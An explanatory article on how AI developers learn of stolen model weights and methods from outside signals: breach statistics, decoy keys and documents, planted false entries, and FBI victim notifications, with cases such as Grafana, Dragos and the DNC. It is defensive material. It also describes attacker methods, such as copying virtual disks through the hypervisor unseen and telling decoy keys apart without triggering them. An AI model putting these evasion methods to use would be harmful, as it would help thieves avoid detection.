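# Learning of AI model theft from outside signals

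## How the victims of AI model theft come to know of it

AI model theft is the unauthorised copying of the files or know-how that a company uses to build and run its AI models. The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. AI developers monitor their own systems for theft, using software that raises alerts and staff who read access logs. If they miss a theft, they may still learn of it from an outside signal, which is first evidence from anywhere other than the victim's own monitoring. It could be a call from the FBI, an email demanding money, a file on a forum or a rival's oddly similar product. Some outside signals are false positives, which point to a theft that didn't happen.

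### What a thief can take

A model's weights hold more value than any other single object a thief could take. RAND, an American research organisation, studied them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. After that, nobody restricts or monitors what the thief does with the model. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably.

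Training code and methods are harder to locate than weights. A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, traces them to source code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Some fit into a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A stolen method gives the thief no working model and is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped thief can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. The owner may recognise a file of stolen weights if it turns up, but would see a stolen method only as someone else's progress, if at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training tricks leave no visible trace outside the company.

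Data is a third target. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the part worth stealing is often the developer's selection and cleaning of it, or the records that customers have entrusted to the developer. Chip and cluster designs are a fourth target. They include the drawings for a company's own processors and the plans for joining thousands of processors into one machine for training.

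A competitor can also copy abilities without taking any file, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Why copying leaves nothing missing

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a stolen model keeps running and nothing appears to be missing. The developer's own evidence of the theft is limited to what its systems recorded at the time, such as an account reading a file or a machine sending an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address. If nothing was recorded, or the thief erased the record, the developer has no evidence of its own.

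RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes and judged that this size makes copying easier to notice or prevent. Size protects less than this suggests, because a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about four and a half hours. An intruder can first shrink the model by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, the same model takes up half a terabyte. Methods and designs are smaller still, so the size of the transfer is even less likely to reveal their theft.

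Developers who rent their machines have a further difficulty. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer. A program called the hypervisor runs many of these on one physical server. The customer can log what happens inside its virtual machine and read the account records that the host chooses to share, but the host holds the logs of the hypervisor, storage and physical network. Someone who copies the virtual disk through those layers doesn't have to log in to the virtual machine, so the customer's own logs may not show the theft.

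Attackers already do this. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of break-ins from Google's incident-response firm, describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that cloned its victims' virtual machines, including some that stored passwords and keys. The group read the clones while they were switched off, so the security software on those systems raised no alert. The executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), calls hypervisors a blind spot because standard security tools often cannot run on them. The victims could have examined those systems themselves, at least in principle. On rented machines the hypervisor belongs to the host, so the customer has to ask the host for information.

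The host may not be obliged to answer. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that contracts with AI vendors may not specify whether the vendor must help with a forensic investigation. A developer would do well to check its hosting contract for the same gap.

Two breaches at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, show how news of a theft passes from a supplier to its customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026. On 23 October criminals attacked the cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and the next day they used the provider to reach those machines. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity that same day, and that the compromised material included model weights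 and datasets. Customers depended on Fireworks to tell them. According to *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News, 2026), the software company Notion heard from Fireworks on 2 November and was first told that only synthetic test data was involved. Six days later Notion had confirmation that the attackers had taken real chat transcripts. The notice from Fireworks was Notion's outside signal, and its first version was wrong.

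### The outside signals

A victim notification is a message from a government body telling an organisation that it appears to have been breached. A leak site is a web page or forum where criminals list victims and publish or sell stolen data. A honeytoken is a decoy credential, file or record with no legitimate use, so any use of it signals theft. It counts as an outside signal when the thief triggers it outside the owner's systems, after the owner's monitoring has missed the copying.

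When a suspicious model appears, the developer looks for a model fingerprint, a feature of the weights or behaviour that identifies a model and the models made from it. Fingerprints may be natural or implanted. A watermark is an identifying mark that the owner puts into a copy, sometimes a different one for each recipient. The suspicious model may be a derived model, made by altering the original's weights, for instance by quantisation or fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training). Testers do white-box testing if they have its weight files, and black-box testing if they can only send it prompts.

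| Outside signal | Who sees it first | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Government warning | An agency, often while it investigates the same attacker elsewhere | That an intruder probably reached the developer's systems; seldom which files left them |
| Warning from a host, customer or reporter | The host's security staff; a customer who finds its data or keys in the wrong hands; a journalist with a source | From a host, access to particular machines at particular times. From the others, that inside material is outside, though not how it got there |
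| Extortion demand or leak-site listing | Whoever opens the message, or researchers who watch leak sites | With genuine samples, that the sender holds those samples; nothing about the rest of the claim |
| Model files online | Forum users and hobbyists who download them | With white-box testing, that the files are the developer's or derive from them; not who took them or when |
| Signs about an employee | A colleague, a manager or the next employer | Motive and opportunity; proof of copying has to come from devices and account logs |
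| A rival's similar model | Users and researchers who try both | On its own, very little: shared public methods, similar data and distillation can all produce a likeness |
| A triggered decoy | The developer or the service that runs the decoy | That somebody got at the place where the decoy lay and used what was there; not that they took anything else |

No row of the table shows both whether a theft happened and how. A file found online can show what somebody took without showing how they took it. A government warning tends to leave open what was taken, since the agency may know a lot about the intruder but not what was on the server.

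### How often outsiders are the first to know

Nobody publishes figures on how AI developers learn that their models have been stolen. The closest data are Mandiant's records of who first noticed each break-in it investigated in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of these investigations. Mandiant separates break-ins that the victim detected internally from those first reported by an outside entity (police, a security company or a business partner) and those revealed by the attacker, typically in a ransom note. It also reports dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first entry and discovery.

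| First detected by | Share of all cases | Median dwell time | Share of ransomware cases | Median dwell time, ransomware | Share of other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days | 53% |
| An outside entity | 34% | 26 days | 15% | 8 days | 37% |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days | 10% |
| All | 100% | 14 days | 100% | 9 days | 100% |

In nearly half of all cases, the first evidence came from outside. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, makes the attacker the most common source of that evidence, because a criminal has to contact the victim to demand a ransom. A thief who wants to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to contact the victim. Among non-ransomware cases, excluding those the attackers themselves disclosed, victims discovered about 59% on their own and learned of the other 41% from outsiders.

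Mandiant's text gives a median of 25 days for cases discovered through outside notification and 9 days for those detected internally. Its chart gives 26 days for outside entities. Mandiant does not explain the difference, but the 25 may combine outside entities with attackers. More importantly, the gap varies by year and region, so outside warnings will not always arrive sixteen days after internal alarms. A year earlier, the two medians were 11 and 10 days. In 2025, they were 38 and 7 days in Japan and the Asia-Pacific, and 21 and 19 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

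The share of internal detections has also risen and fallen. In Mandiant's yearly series it fell from 62% in 2017 to 37% in 2022, and it rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Kutscher takes the recent rise as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing into their own systems. That may be true, but the share was lower in 2025 than in 2017.

For theft of weights or methods, the most relevant median time to discovery is probably the 122 days that Mandiant reports for espionage. Mandiant found the same median for North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities. Both groups try to stay unnoticed, as a model thief would. Across all cases, 11.6% of intrusions went undiscovered for more than six months, and a few last longer than companies keep the records needed to reconstruct them. Intrusions with one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, went undiscovered for an average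 of 393 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days.

Dwell time is also the wrong measure for some purposes. An owner of stolen material wants to know the detection lag, the time from the copying until the owner learns of it. If an intruder enters in January, copies the weights in May and is caught a week later, the dwell time is four months and the lag is a week. The lag can be longer than the dwell time if investigators catch an intruder quickly but find out only much later that files were taken. If the thief is an employee who was allowed to open the files, there is no break-in to count from, so only the lag can be measured.

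The figures describe Mandiant's clients, and companies hire an incident-response firm when they have a problem they can't handle alone. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never hire one, which would make outside warnings look more common than they are, though by how much is unknown. The clients come from all industries, and high-tech companies were the largest group, at 17% of investigations. Mandiant mentions attacks on companies that develop AI but doesn't give a number.

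Most of the cases also did not involve the relevant kind of theft. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations, and in many of those the attackers wanted passwords and information about the network. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the cases where the way in was known, and most of them were North Korean IT workers. Such statistics rarely include engineers who take designs to a competitor, and they do not include a rival's suspiciously similar model.

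A developer who receives a warning also can't use these percentages to estimate how likely it is that the warning reflects a real breach. The percentages give the chance that a confirmed breach was first discovered through an outsider's warning, and the data leave out organisations that received a warning, investigated and found nothing.

The figures also leave out every breach that nobody has found. An undiscovered intrusion has no recorded dwell time or first detector, and one that began in 2025 and is found in 2028 will count towards the 2028 figures. Copying disturbs nothing, so silent thefts of weights, code and designs are the most likely to be missing. The 14-day median, and even the 122-day one, may therefore understate how long intrusions go unnoticed.

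## Planting decoys that report when stolen material is used

A developer is more likely to learn of a theft it didn't notice if it has already planted decoys, called honeytokens or canary tokens, among its real files. Some kinds alert the developer only when the thief tries to use them, perhaps weeks later and on a computer the developer has never seen.

### How a decoy key works

A key to a cloud account makes good bait because anyone who finds one in a stolen folder will want to know what it opens. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, issues customers with access keys, pairs of text strings that programs use to prove who is making a request, such as to read a file or start a machine. To make a decoy, the owner creates an AWS user with no permissions and generates a key for it, as the security company Trend Micro describes. Amazon recognises the key as real, but it doesn't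 give access to anything.

The owner then leaves the key where a thief would expect to find one. Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*, a help page from a company that supplies decoys, suggests private code repositories and developers' machines. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), a guide by a software company that caught an intruder this way, adds shared drives, build servers and the settings of automated systems that test and release code. An AI developer might choose its training-code repository, its training cluster's configuration files and the folder of scripts that load the weights. Grafana Labs advises planting a separate key in each place, recording each key's owner and location, and giving it a dull name such as AWS_API_CREDS.

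When the thief tries the key, Amazon logs the attempt, and software that watches the log sends an alert. The programmer longmun published the record of one such attempt in *aws-canary*. At 10:23:21 UTC on 1 June 2026, somebody used the decoy to send a GetCallerIdentity request, which identifies the key's owner. The alert gave the time, the request, the network address it came from, the sending program and the key's identifier. longmun's alerts take about one to five minutes to arrive. Thinkst warns of a delay of 2 to 30 minutes while the record passes through Amazon's logging system.

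The alert can also include any note the owner wrote when planting the key (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018, *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*). That note may be the most useful part, because it identifies the place the thief reached. The name of the program that used the key can help distinguish a person typing commands from a script that tries every key it finds. The network address is less reliable, since thieves can hide behind a VPN, and some alerts don't include an address. If one of Amazon's own services triggers the key, the log may contain only a host name, according to Thinkst's *Alert Annotation AWS API Key Canarytoken No Source IP*. Thinkst advises owners to treat the key as compromised anyway.

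The alert has to reach somebody who can act on it at any hour. Grafana Labs sends its alerts to a chat channel and to a paging system that contacts the security engineer on duty and the security managers. An intruder inside the company's chat could read the alert there, so a second channel outside the company's network makes sense. If the thief might be an employee, the list of recipients should be short. The company should plant a new key in place of the triggered one but keep the old one for the investigation, because the thief may use it again or sell it.

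### Intrusions that decoy keys exposed

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems. In April 2025 it enabled a faulty automated workflow on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and an outsider used the flaw to steal stored credentials. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for credentials and tests whether they work. At least one of the stolen keys was a decoy. When TruffleHog tested it by sending a GetCallerIdentity request to Amazon Web Services, Thinkst, which was watching the account behind the key, alerted Grafana's security staff. Grafana Labs says they contained the intrusion within minutes.

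The company had planted some keys shared by all its repositories and others specific to a single repository, so the alert showed where the intruder had got in. The intruder also deleted the workflow runs and the copy of the code used in the attack, but could not delete Amazon's record of the request. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), published two days after the alert, says the decoy was one of thousands. The intruder had reached secrets in five public repositories. In its later review, Grafana Labs reported that an investigation lasting until 12 May had found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data. All of this is the company's own account. The decoy worked because the intruder used a tool that tests keys automatically, and the tool did not detect that this one was fake.

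In 2026 HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, ran a much larger test on companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that his team put decoys into two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a web address that existed nowhere else, a fake login and a real but empty AWS key. Any use of one identified the prompt, the model and the route by which it leaked. The test ran from July to November, and thieves took about 200 of the keys in the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that they tried some within hours, then made tens of thousands of requests. They searched for stored files and tried to give themselves more access. None of the three providers knew about the breaches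 until Dragos alerted them.

The decoy keys are better evidence of theft than the decoy web addresses. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an address that somebody in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Another turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat. A provider that keeps its customers' prompts, or passes them to another company, could cause this without a break-in, and Dragos found resellers reading prompts with ordinary logging features. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for using a key to search somebody else's cloud account for files and try to gain wider access to it.

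Dragos was only a customer of these providers, but it knew about the breaches before they did. Any company that gives its material to suppliers can use the same method. Atlassian, another software company, describes leaving a decoy key with each outside service, so that the customer gets a warning if an intruder there tries the key, even if the service has noticed nothing. An AI developer could do this with its cloud host, its data-labelling contractors and anyone else who holds its files. Notion relied on Fireworks to find out what hackers had taken, and the first answer it received was wrong. Notion might have had its own evidence if its chat records had contained a decoy and the thieves had tried it.

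### Documents, storage and weight files

A decoy document contains a link to a hidden item, such as an image, on a server that the owner monitors. When somebody opens the document, their software fetches the item and the server logs the time, the network address and the software used, according to the blog Hive Security. AI developers' methods are in documents and messages as well as in code, so a memo on how to train an unreleased model would be plausible bait. But the owner gets no alert if the thief opens the document offline, uses software that blocks remote images or copies out only the text.

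Storage can hold decoys too. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a free tool that creates fake storage buckets, database tables and stored settings in the customer's own AWS account. An intruder might open what looks like a folder of saved weights and set off an alert. Unlike a decoy key, this can catch the thief during the theft. However, the tool is part of the owner's own monitoring and has some of the same blind spots. An intruder who takes the weights from a cloned disk, as the espionage group in Mandiant's account might have done, would not open the fake bucket or set off the alert.

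Fake weight files are of little use once a thief has copied them, because a computer that loads one has no reason to contact anybody. To learn about use elsewhere, the owner would have to pack something else with the file, such as a set-up script containing a decoy key or a manual that loads a remote image. Files in some older formats for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, can run code when loaded, and that code could in principle send a message. Newer formats prevent this, and planting code that runs on a stranger's computer might itself be illegal. The fake also has to look right. If the real model takes up two terabytes, a thief who sorts files by size will pass over a decoy of two gigabytes. Marks implanted in the real weights don't send messages either, so the owner has to find a suspect model before testing it for the marks.

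### False entries in a copier's product

A false entry can reveal copying without sending the owner a message. The owner plants something untrue or odd in its own product and watches for it in other people's. Mapmakers have drawn streets that don't exist for this purpose. eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Execs Tussle over Bing Accusations* quotes Google's Matt Cutts in 2011 comparing this practice to a test that Google had run on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

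Google's engineers had become suspicious of Bing around May 2010, according to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*. When somebody searched for "torsoraphy", a misspelling of the medical term "tarsorrhaphy", Google corrected the spelling and listed the right Wikipedia page first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google noticed that the two engines' top ten results overlapped much more than before.

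Google then wrote code that could force a chosen page to the top of its results for a given search. It made up about 100 searches that people were unlikely to type, such as "hiybbprqag", and attached an unrelated page to each. Both engines had previously returned nothing for these searches, or only a few poor matches. From 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on, and clicked on the planted results. By 31 December, some of the planted pages were appearing on Bing. Between 7 and 9 of the 100 eventually appeared, depending on when Google checked. Google's blog, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*, also gives the number of planted searches as about 100.

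Bing had no other reason to match those pages with those searches, so the information must have come from Google's results, directly or indirectly. Microsoft said it had used data from customers who had agreed to share it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google says Microsoft’s Bing is copying its search results* (2011). In eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*, a Microsoft executive says that browsing data was one of more than 1,000 signals that Bing used to rank pages. Microsoft's explanation is consistent with the test, because Google's engineers had switched on the features that share such data and had then clicked on the links. The decoys showed that Google's results were influencing Bing's, but the two companies still disagreed about whether this was copying. A Google executive called it cheating but hesitated to call it illegal.

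The test also had a drawback for Google, which had to build a way to rank pages by hand after long claiming it had none. It promised to remove the code afterwards and added a safeguard that would withdraw a planted page if real users started searching for the term it was planted under.

Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, marked real text instead of inventing entries. It mixed curly and straight apostrophes in the lyrics of some new songs so that the pattern spelled "RED HANDED" in Morse code. The journalist Blake Brittain reports Genius's claim that the pattern soon appeared in lyrics in Google's information boxes. Google may not have copied the lyrics itself. According to the Second Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court that heard the case, Genius alleged that a company called LyricFind had copied the transcriptions and licensed them to Google. A mark like this can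 show where the material ended up without showing who took it.

Genius sued Google and LyricFind and lost. Dinsmore's *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve $50 Million Genius Lawsuit*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Genius held no copyright in the lyrics because it licensed them from their owners. It had to rely on its terms of service, which forbade visitors from copying its content for competing businesses. A district court dismissed the case in August 2020, finding that federal copyright law overrode such claims. The Second Circuit agreed in March 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2023, as SCOTUSblog's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* records. The courts threw out the claims at the first stage, so they never had to decide whether the apostrophes proved copying. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022)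 interprets the appeal ruling to mean that people can generally copy a transcription without the curator's permission if the curator doesn't own the copyright. An AI developer whose dataset consists largely of other people's text might face the same obstacle, even with strong evidence of copying.

An AI developer could plant false entries in a dataset it licenses out, or train its model to give an invented answer to a question nobody would ask. If a rival's model repeated the false entries or the invented answer, it was probably trained on the dataset or on the first model's outputs. This works only while the planted material stays secret, because once somebody posts it online, any company that collects text from the web may pick it up innocently.

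### The chance that a decoy goes off

Suppose a developer plants 10 decoys among its files, and a thief copies 10% of the files at random and later uses 20% of what he copied. Each decoy has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of being copied and used, and so a 98% chance of not reporting. If the decoys are independent of each other, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

The thief has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of taking at least one decoy. In nearly three quarters of the thefts where this happens, the owner gets no alert because the thief never uses a decoy.

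| Decoys planted | Share of files taken | Share of stolen files used | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 89% |

The developer controls the first column completely and has some influence over the second. Planting more decoys helps a lot, and so does putting them next to the files a thief is most likely to want, so that he takes them too.

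The table is probably too optimistic because it treats the decoys as independent. A thief who runs TruffleHog over the stolen files tests every key in them, while another thief may test none. Suppose one thief in five tests every key and the rest test none. The average share used is still 20%, but the chance of an alert with 10 decoys falls to 0.2 × 65%, or 13%, and it can't exceed 20% however many decoys the developer plants. It's therefore better to mix decoys that depend on different habits, since a thief who never tests a key may still open a document.

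Google's test gives a rough rate for false entries. If each entry has a 7% to 9% chance of appearing in the copier's product, 10 entries would give a 52% to 61% chance of at least one match. With 100, a match would be almost certain. The rate is weak evidence about other copiers because it came from one search engine with its own way of collecting data. The Dragos figures can't be used to estimate a rate for keys. The 200 stolen keys were a tiny share of those in the two million prompts, but most of the prompts probably never passed through the three breached providers.

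How soon a decoy gives warning also depends on the thief. The Dragos keys were in use within hours. iTnews' *Researchers feed infostealer gangs booby-trapped session cookies* describes an experiment in which Will Frame and Jacob Torrey planted decoy session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, on their own machines and deliberately infected those machines with malware that steals login data. Nobody tried the cookies for about three days. Then somebody made a few checks, which Frame thinks were almost certainly the sellers testing their stock, and login attempts rose sharply once buyers had the data. An owner who acts on the first check may be able to cancel the real logins before anyone buys them. A spy who steals weights for his own use has no stock to test and may have no reason to try the credentials.

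### Why decoys stay silent or go off for nothing

A thief who copies the weights and runs them offline on his own machines won't set off a decoy key or document unless he also uses one. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nobody has taken anything. In the example above, the decoys send no alert in 82% of thefts.

Careful thieves can also recognise some decoys. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that this matters only if the thief can do it without triggering the alert. That is now possible with Thinkst's free keys, which Grafana Labs says TruffleHog identifies without contacting Amazon. An AWS key encodes the number of the account that issued it, so a program can compare that number with a list of accounts known to issue decoys. Grafana Labs had paid for the commercial version, which TruffleHog did not recognise. If the company had used the free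 version, its intruder might have escaped notice.

A skilled thief might instead test the key with an obscure request that Amazon doesn't normally log, so Thinkst also checks several times a day whether anyone has used each key. It raises a separate alert if it finds use with no matching log entry, and considers these alerts especially serious because they suggest a sophisticated attacker.

People sometimes set off canary tokens for reasons unrelated to theft, even though nobody should be using them and Hive Security claims they produce no false positives by design. Before Grafana Labs announced its decoys to staff, several employees triggered them while looking around. The company could resolve these alarms by asking the employees why they had used the credentials. According to Grafana Labs, telling staff about decoys reduces false alarms, but the knowledge may reach an attacker, and secrecy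 is better for catching insiders. An AI developer worried about its own engineers has a strong reason to tell only a few people and accept the extra alarms.

Decoys in public places cause many more false alarms. nelson.cloud's *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site* describes a decoy key that its author put in a file on his website. The first alert came after about two minutes, and about ten came within an hour. SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, describes a similar test in which attackers used every key, though the one on a shopping website went unused for three days. These results show only that automated scanners search the internet for keys. A developer that wants a decoy to be evidence of a break-in should put it only where an outsider would have to break in to find it, and check that no copy has slipped into public code.

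After a genuine alert from a decoy in the training-code repository, investigators would need to check the account and storage logs, if they still exist, to find out whether the thief also took the weights.

Decoys also need maintenance. When the IT department reinstalls a laptop, it wipes any decoy on it, and a key in a folder that engineers have abandoned will no longer tempt anybody. Some vendors sell tools that automate this work. GitGuardian's product plants decoys across all of a company's machines, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), which GitGuardian sponsored. Grafana Labs recommends triggering a few decoys on purpose after planting them, to check that the alerts arrive and that staff know what to do. If the service that watches the decoys fails, or an intruder takes it over, the alerts stop and the owner may not notice.

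## Handling a warning from a government agency

A decoy raises an alert only if the thief uses it, but a government agency may learn of the theft from something else the thief does and tell the owner in a victim notification.

### How an agency can know before the victim

Investigators follow an intruder from one victim to the next. Intruders often run several break-ins through one rented server, so an agency that seizes the server may find addresses, passwords or files belonging to companies that have noticed nothing. One victim's investigation can lead to the server. Chipmakers have learned of thefts through inquiries that began at other firms. Intelligence agencies that watch a foreign hacking group may also see it exchanging traffic with a company's network.

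*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), examines how the FBI notified victims of cyber intrusions from November 2014 to December 2017. DOJ OIG (2019) announced the audit's release on 1 April 2019. FBI staff told the auditors that the FBI or a partner agency typically identifies victims during an investigation, and that many victims don't know about the intrusion until the FBI calls.

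At that time, according to the audit, an FBI unit called CyWatch received the information, rated its severity and sent it to a manager at headquarters, who decided whether to notify the victim. CyWatch then passed the task to the field office nearest the victim. Agents there could visit, phone or email, and preferred to visit organisations they didn't already know. For more serious incidents, the agencies were supposed to hold a conference call first, ideally within four hours of identifying the incident. The agent who spoke to the victim often hadn't worked on the investigation and knew only what was in the written request.

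### Who sends warnings in late 2026

Three American agencies matter most. The FBI investigates intrusions and delivers many of the warnings in person. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations protect and repair their systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from electronic communications, and the FBI uses some of it to notify victims. The three also publish general advisories, such as the one on distillation in September 2026, but an advisory goes to everybody and doesn't mean the reader is a victim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning, which alerts organisations to suspicious activity involving network addresses and domain names they have registered with it.

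Since late 2022, CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative has also used tips from intelligence agencies, security companies and internet infrastructure operators to warn organisations that criminals are preparing to encrypt or steal their data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a single employee, David Stern, sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. He resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job at another agency in Boston or leave. CISA says the programme continues, but some of Cybersecurity Dive's sources said it had depended on Stern's relationships with the researchers who supplied the tips.

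The rest of CISA has shrunk too, with nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to Senate hearing figures reported in MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at nearly a third of the workforce. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut further. MeriTalk reports a reduction of $385 million and about 867 posts, while *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports $700 million and a possible 900 layoffs. At the hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the proposed cuts would fall on programmes that warn utilities and states of threats.

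At the same time, CISA is hiring. DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) reports that the agency had about 250 prospective recruits awaiting clearance in September. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House said on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. CISA has also promised to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days of 26 October. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) notes that nobody outside the agency will know which services will lose resources until the review ends. An AI developer would be unwise to rely on CISA alone and should also have a contact at its local FBI office.

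### Why warnings come late and say little

The auditors heard from 14 organisations that had received FBI notices. Seven said that at least one notice had come too late, or with too little detail, to be useful. An FBI agent gave one company thorough information about an event, but nine months after it happened, and the company had trouble obtaining logs that old and had to hire an outside firm. An AI developer that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days would be in the same position. The auditors picked the 14 themselves, so the proportion among all victims could be higher or lower than half.

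Secrecy causes much of the delay. The FBI told the auditors that intelligence from other agencies is almost always classified as Secret or higher. Before an agent can share it, the agency that produced it has to approve an unclassified version, known as a tear-line. Agencies also mask the names and network addresses of American organisations in intelligence reports, so the FBI may have to ask who the victim is before it can call them. An agent who knows that an intruder sent two terabytes to a particular server last Tuesday might only be able to tell the developer to look for unusual traffic.

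An open investigation can also delay a warning, because a victim who reacts may alert the intruder. EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the FBI's procedures through a lawsuit, says in *FBI Victim Notification Procedures 'Unreliable' and 'Incomplete'* (2019) that the procedures require agents to notify victims even when doing so may interfere with another investigation. The audit describes a weaker rule, under which agents must *consider* notifying the victim in those circumstances, so they can still decide to wait.

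Sometimes the agency has only a network address. The FBI's practice was to notify the owner or operator of the compromised computer, which could be the cloud host if the developer rents its machines. The developer would then hear nothing unless the host passed the warning on. Similarly, intruders breached two Florida counties in 2016, but state election officials learned of it only about two years later, partly because the FBI treated the counties as the victims and protected their identities. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reports that the FBI changed this policy for elections and now plans to tell a state's top election official at about the same time as the county. The FBI has made no such promise to companies whose suppliers receive a warning.

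The FBI accepted all twelve recommendations the Inspector General addressed to it. In December 2018 it agreed to set minimum contents for a notice, add guidance on timeliness and train agents to record notices properly. It was also replacing Cyber Guardian, the database it used to track notices. The auditors expected the new system to fix some of the errors, though staff would still have to enter some notices by hand. None of these changes would make classified material easier to share.

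### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the main switchboard of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organisation. The switchboard passed him to the help desk, which passed him to Yared Tamene, the IT director. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017), Tamene described under oath what followed. The committee released the interview in May 2020, according to Government Executive's *FBI Got Everything It Asked for in DNC Investigation* (2020).

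The agent said that suspicious web traffic was leaving the DNC's network, and gave the ending of the web address it was going to. He gave no times or network addresses. He called the intruders "the Dukes", a name that not all security companies used, and asked Tamene to investigate without alerting them. Tamene's team searched the firewall and system logs, found nothing and told the agent so. Tamene rated his concern at four or five on a scale of one to ten.

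The agent got in touch at least monthly after that. Other agencies were giving him information that was already three weeks to a month old. He first mentioned Russians in November. When they met in February 2016, he handed over strips of paper listing the times of some of the December traffic, with the addresses blacked out. The team searched the logs from November to January and again found nothing. Tamene had begun to suspect that the firewall wasn't recording the right things. He had a new one running by March, but it couldn't show traffic from the previous year.

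In April the FBI asked for records from the DNC's email servers. Tamene wanted legal approval, so he brought in the chief operating officer and the lawyers. The DNC sent about 15 gigabytes of records on 29 April, about ten days after the request. The day before, Tamene's team had noticed somebody opening several users' password vaults. The intruder turned out to be a second Russian group, unconnected with the FBI's warnings. The DNC then hired the security company CrowdStrike, whose tools also found the Dukes within days.

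The transcript doesn't support the claim that the DNC ignored the FBI for months. Tamene's team searched after every contact, and he told his supervisor about each one, though he didn't know whether the supervisor told anybody else. The warning was true and the team took it seriously, but they lacked the details and tools to confirm it. The DNC could have hired specialists in September instead of the following spring if somebody with the authority to pay for them had known about the calls.

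The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar view in August 2020. CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies* quotes its findings that communication was inadequate on both sides and that the FBI had no formal process for taking its warnings to more senior people at the DNC. The committee thought the FBI should have gone to those people much sooner. It also found that the DNC was hesitant to deal with the FBI, which was then investigating Hillary Clinton's email servers.

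### What to do when the call comes

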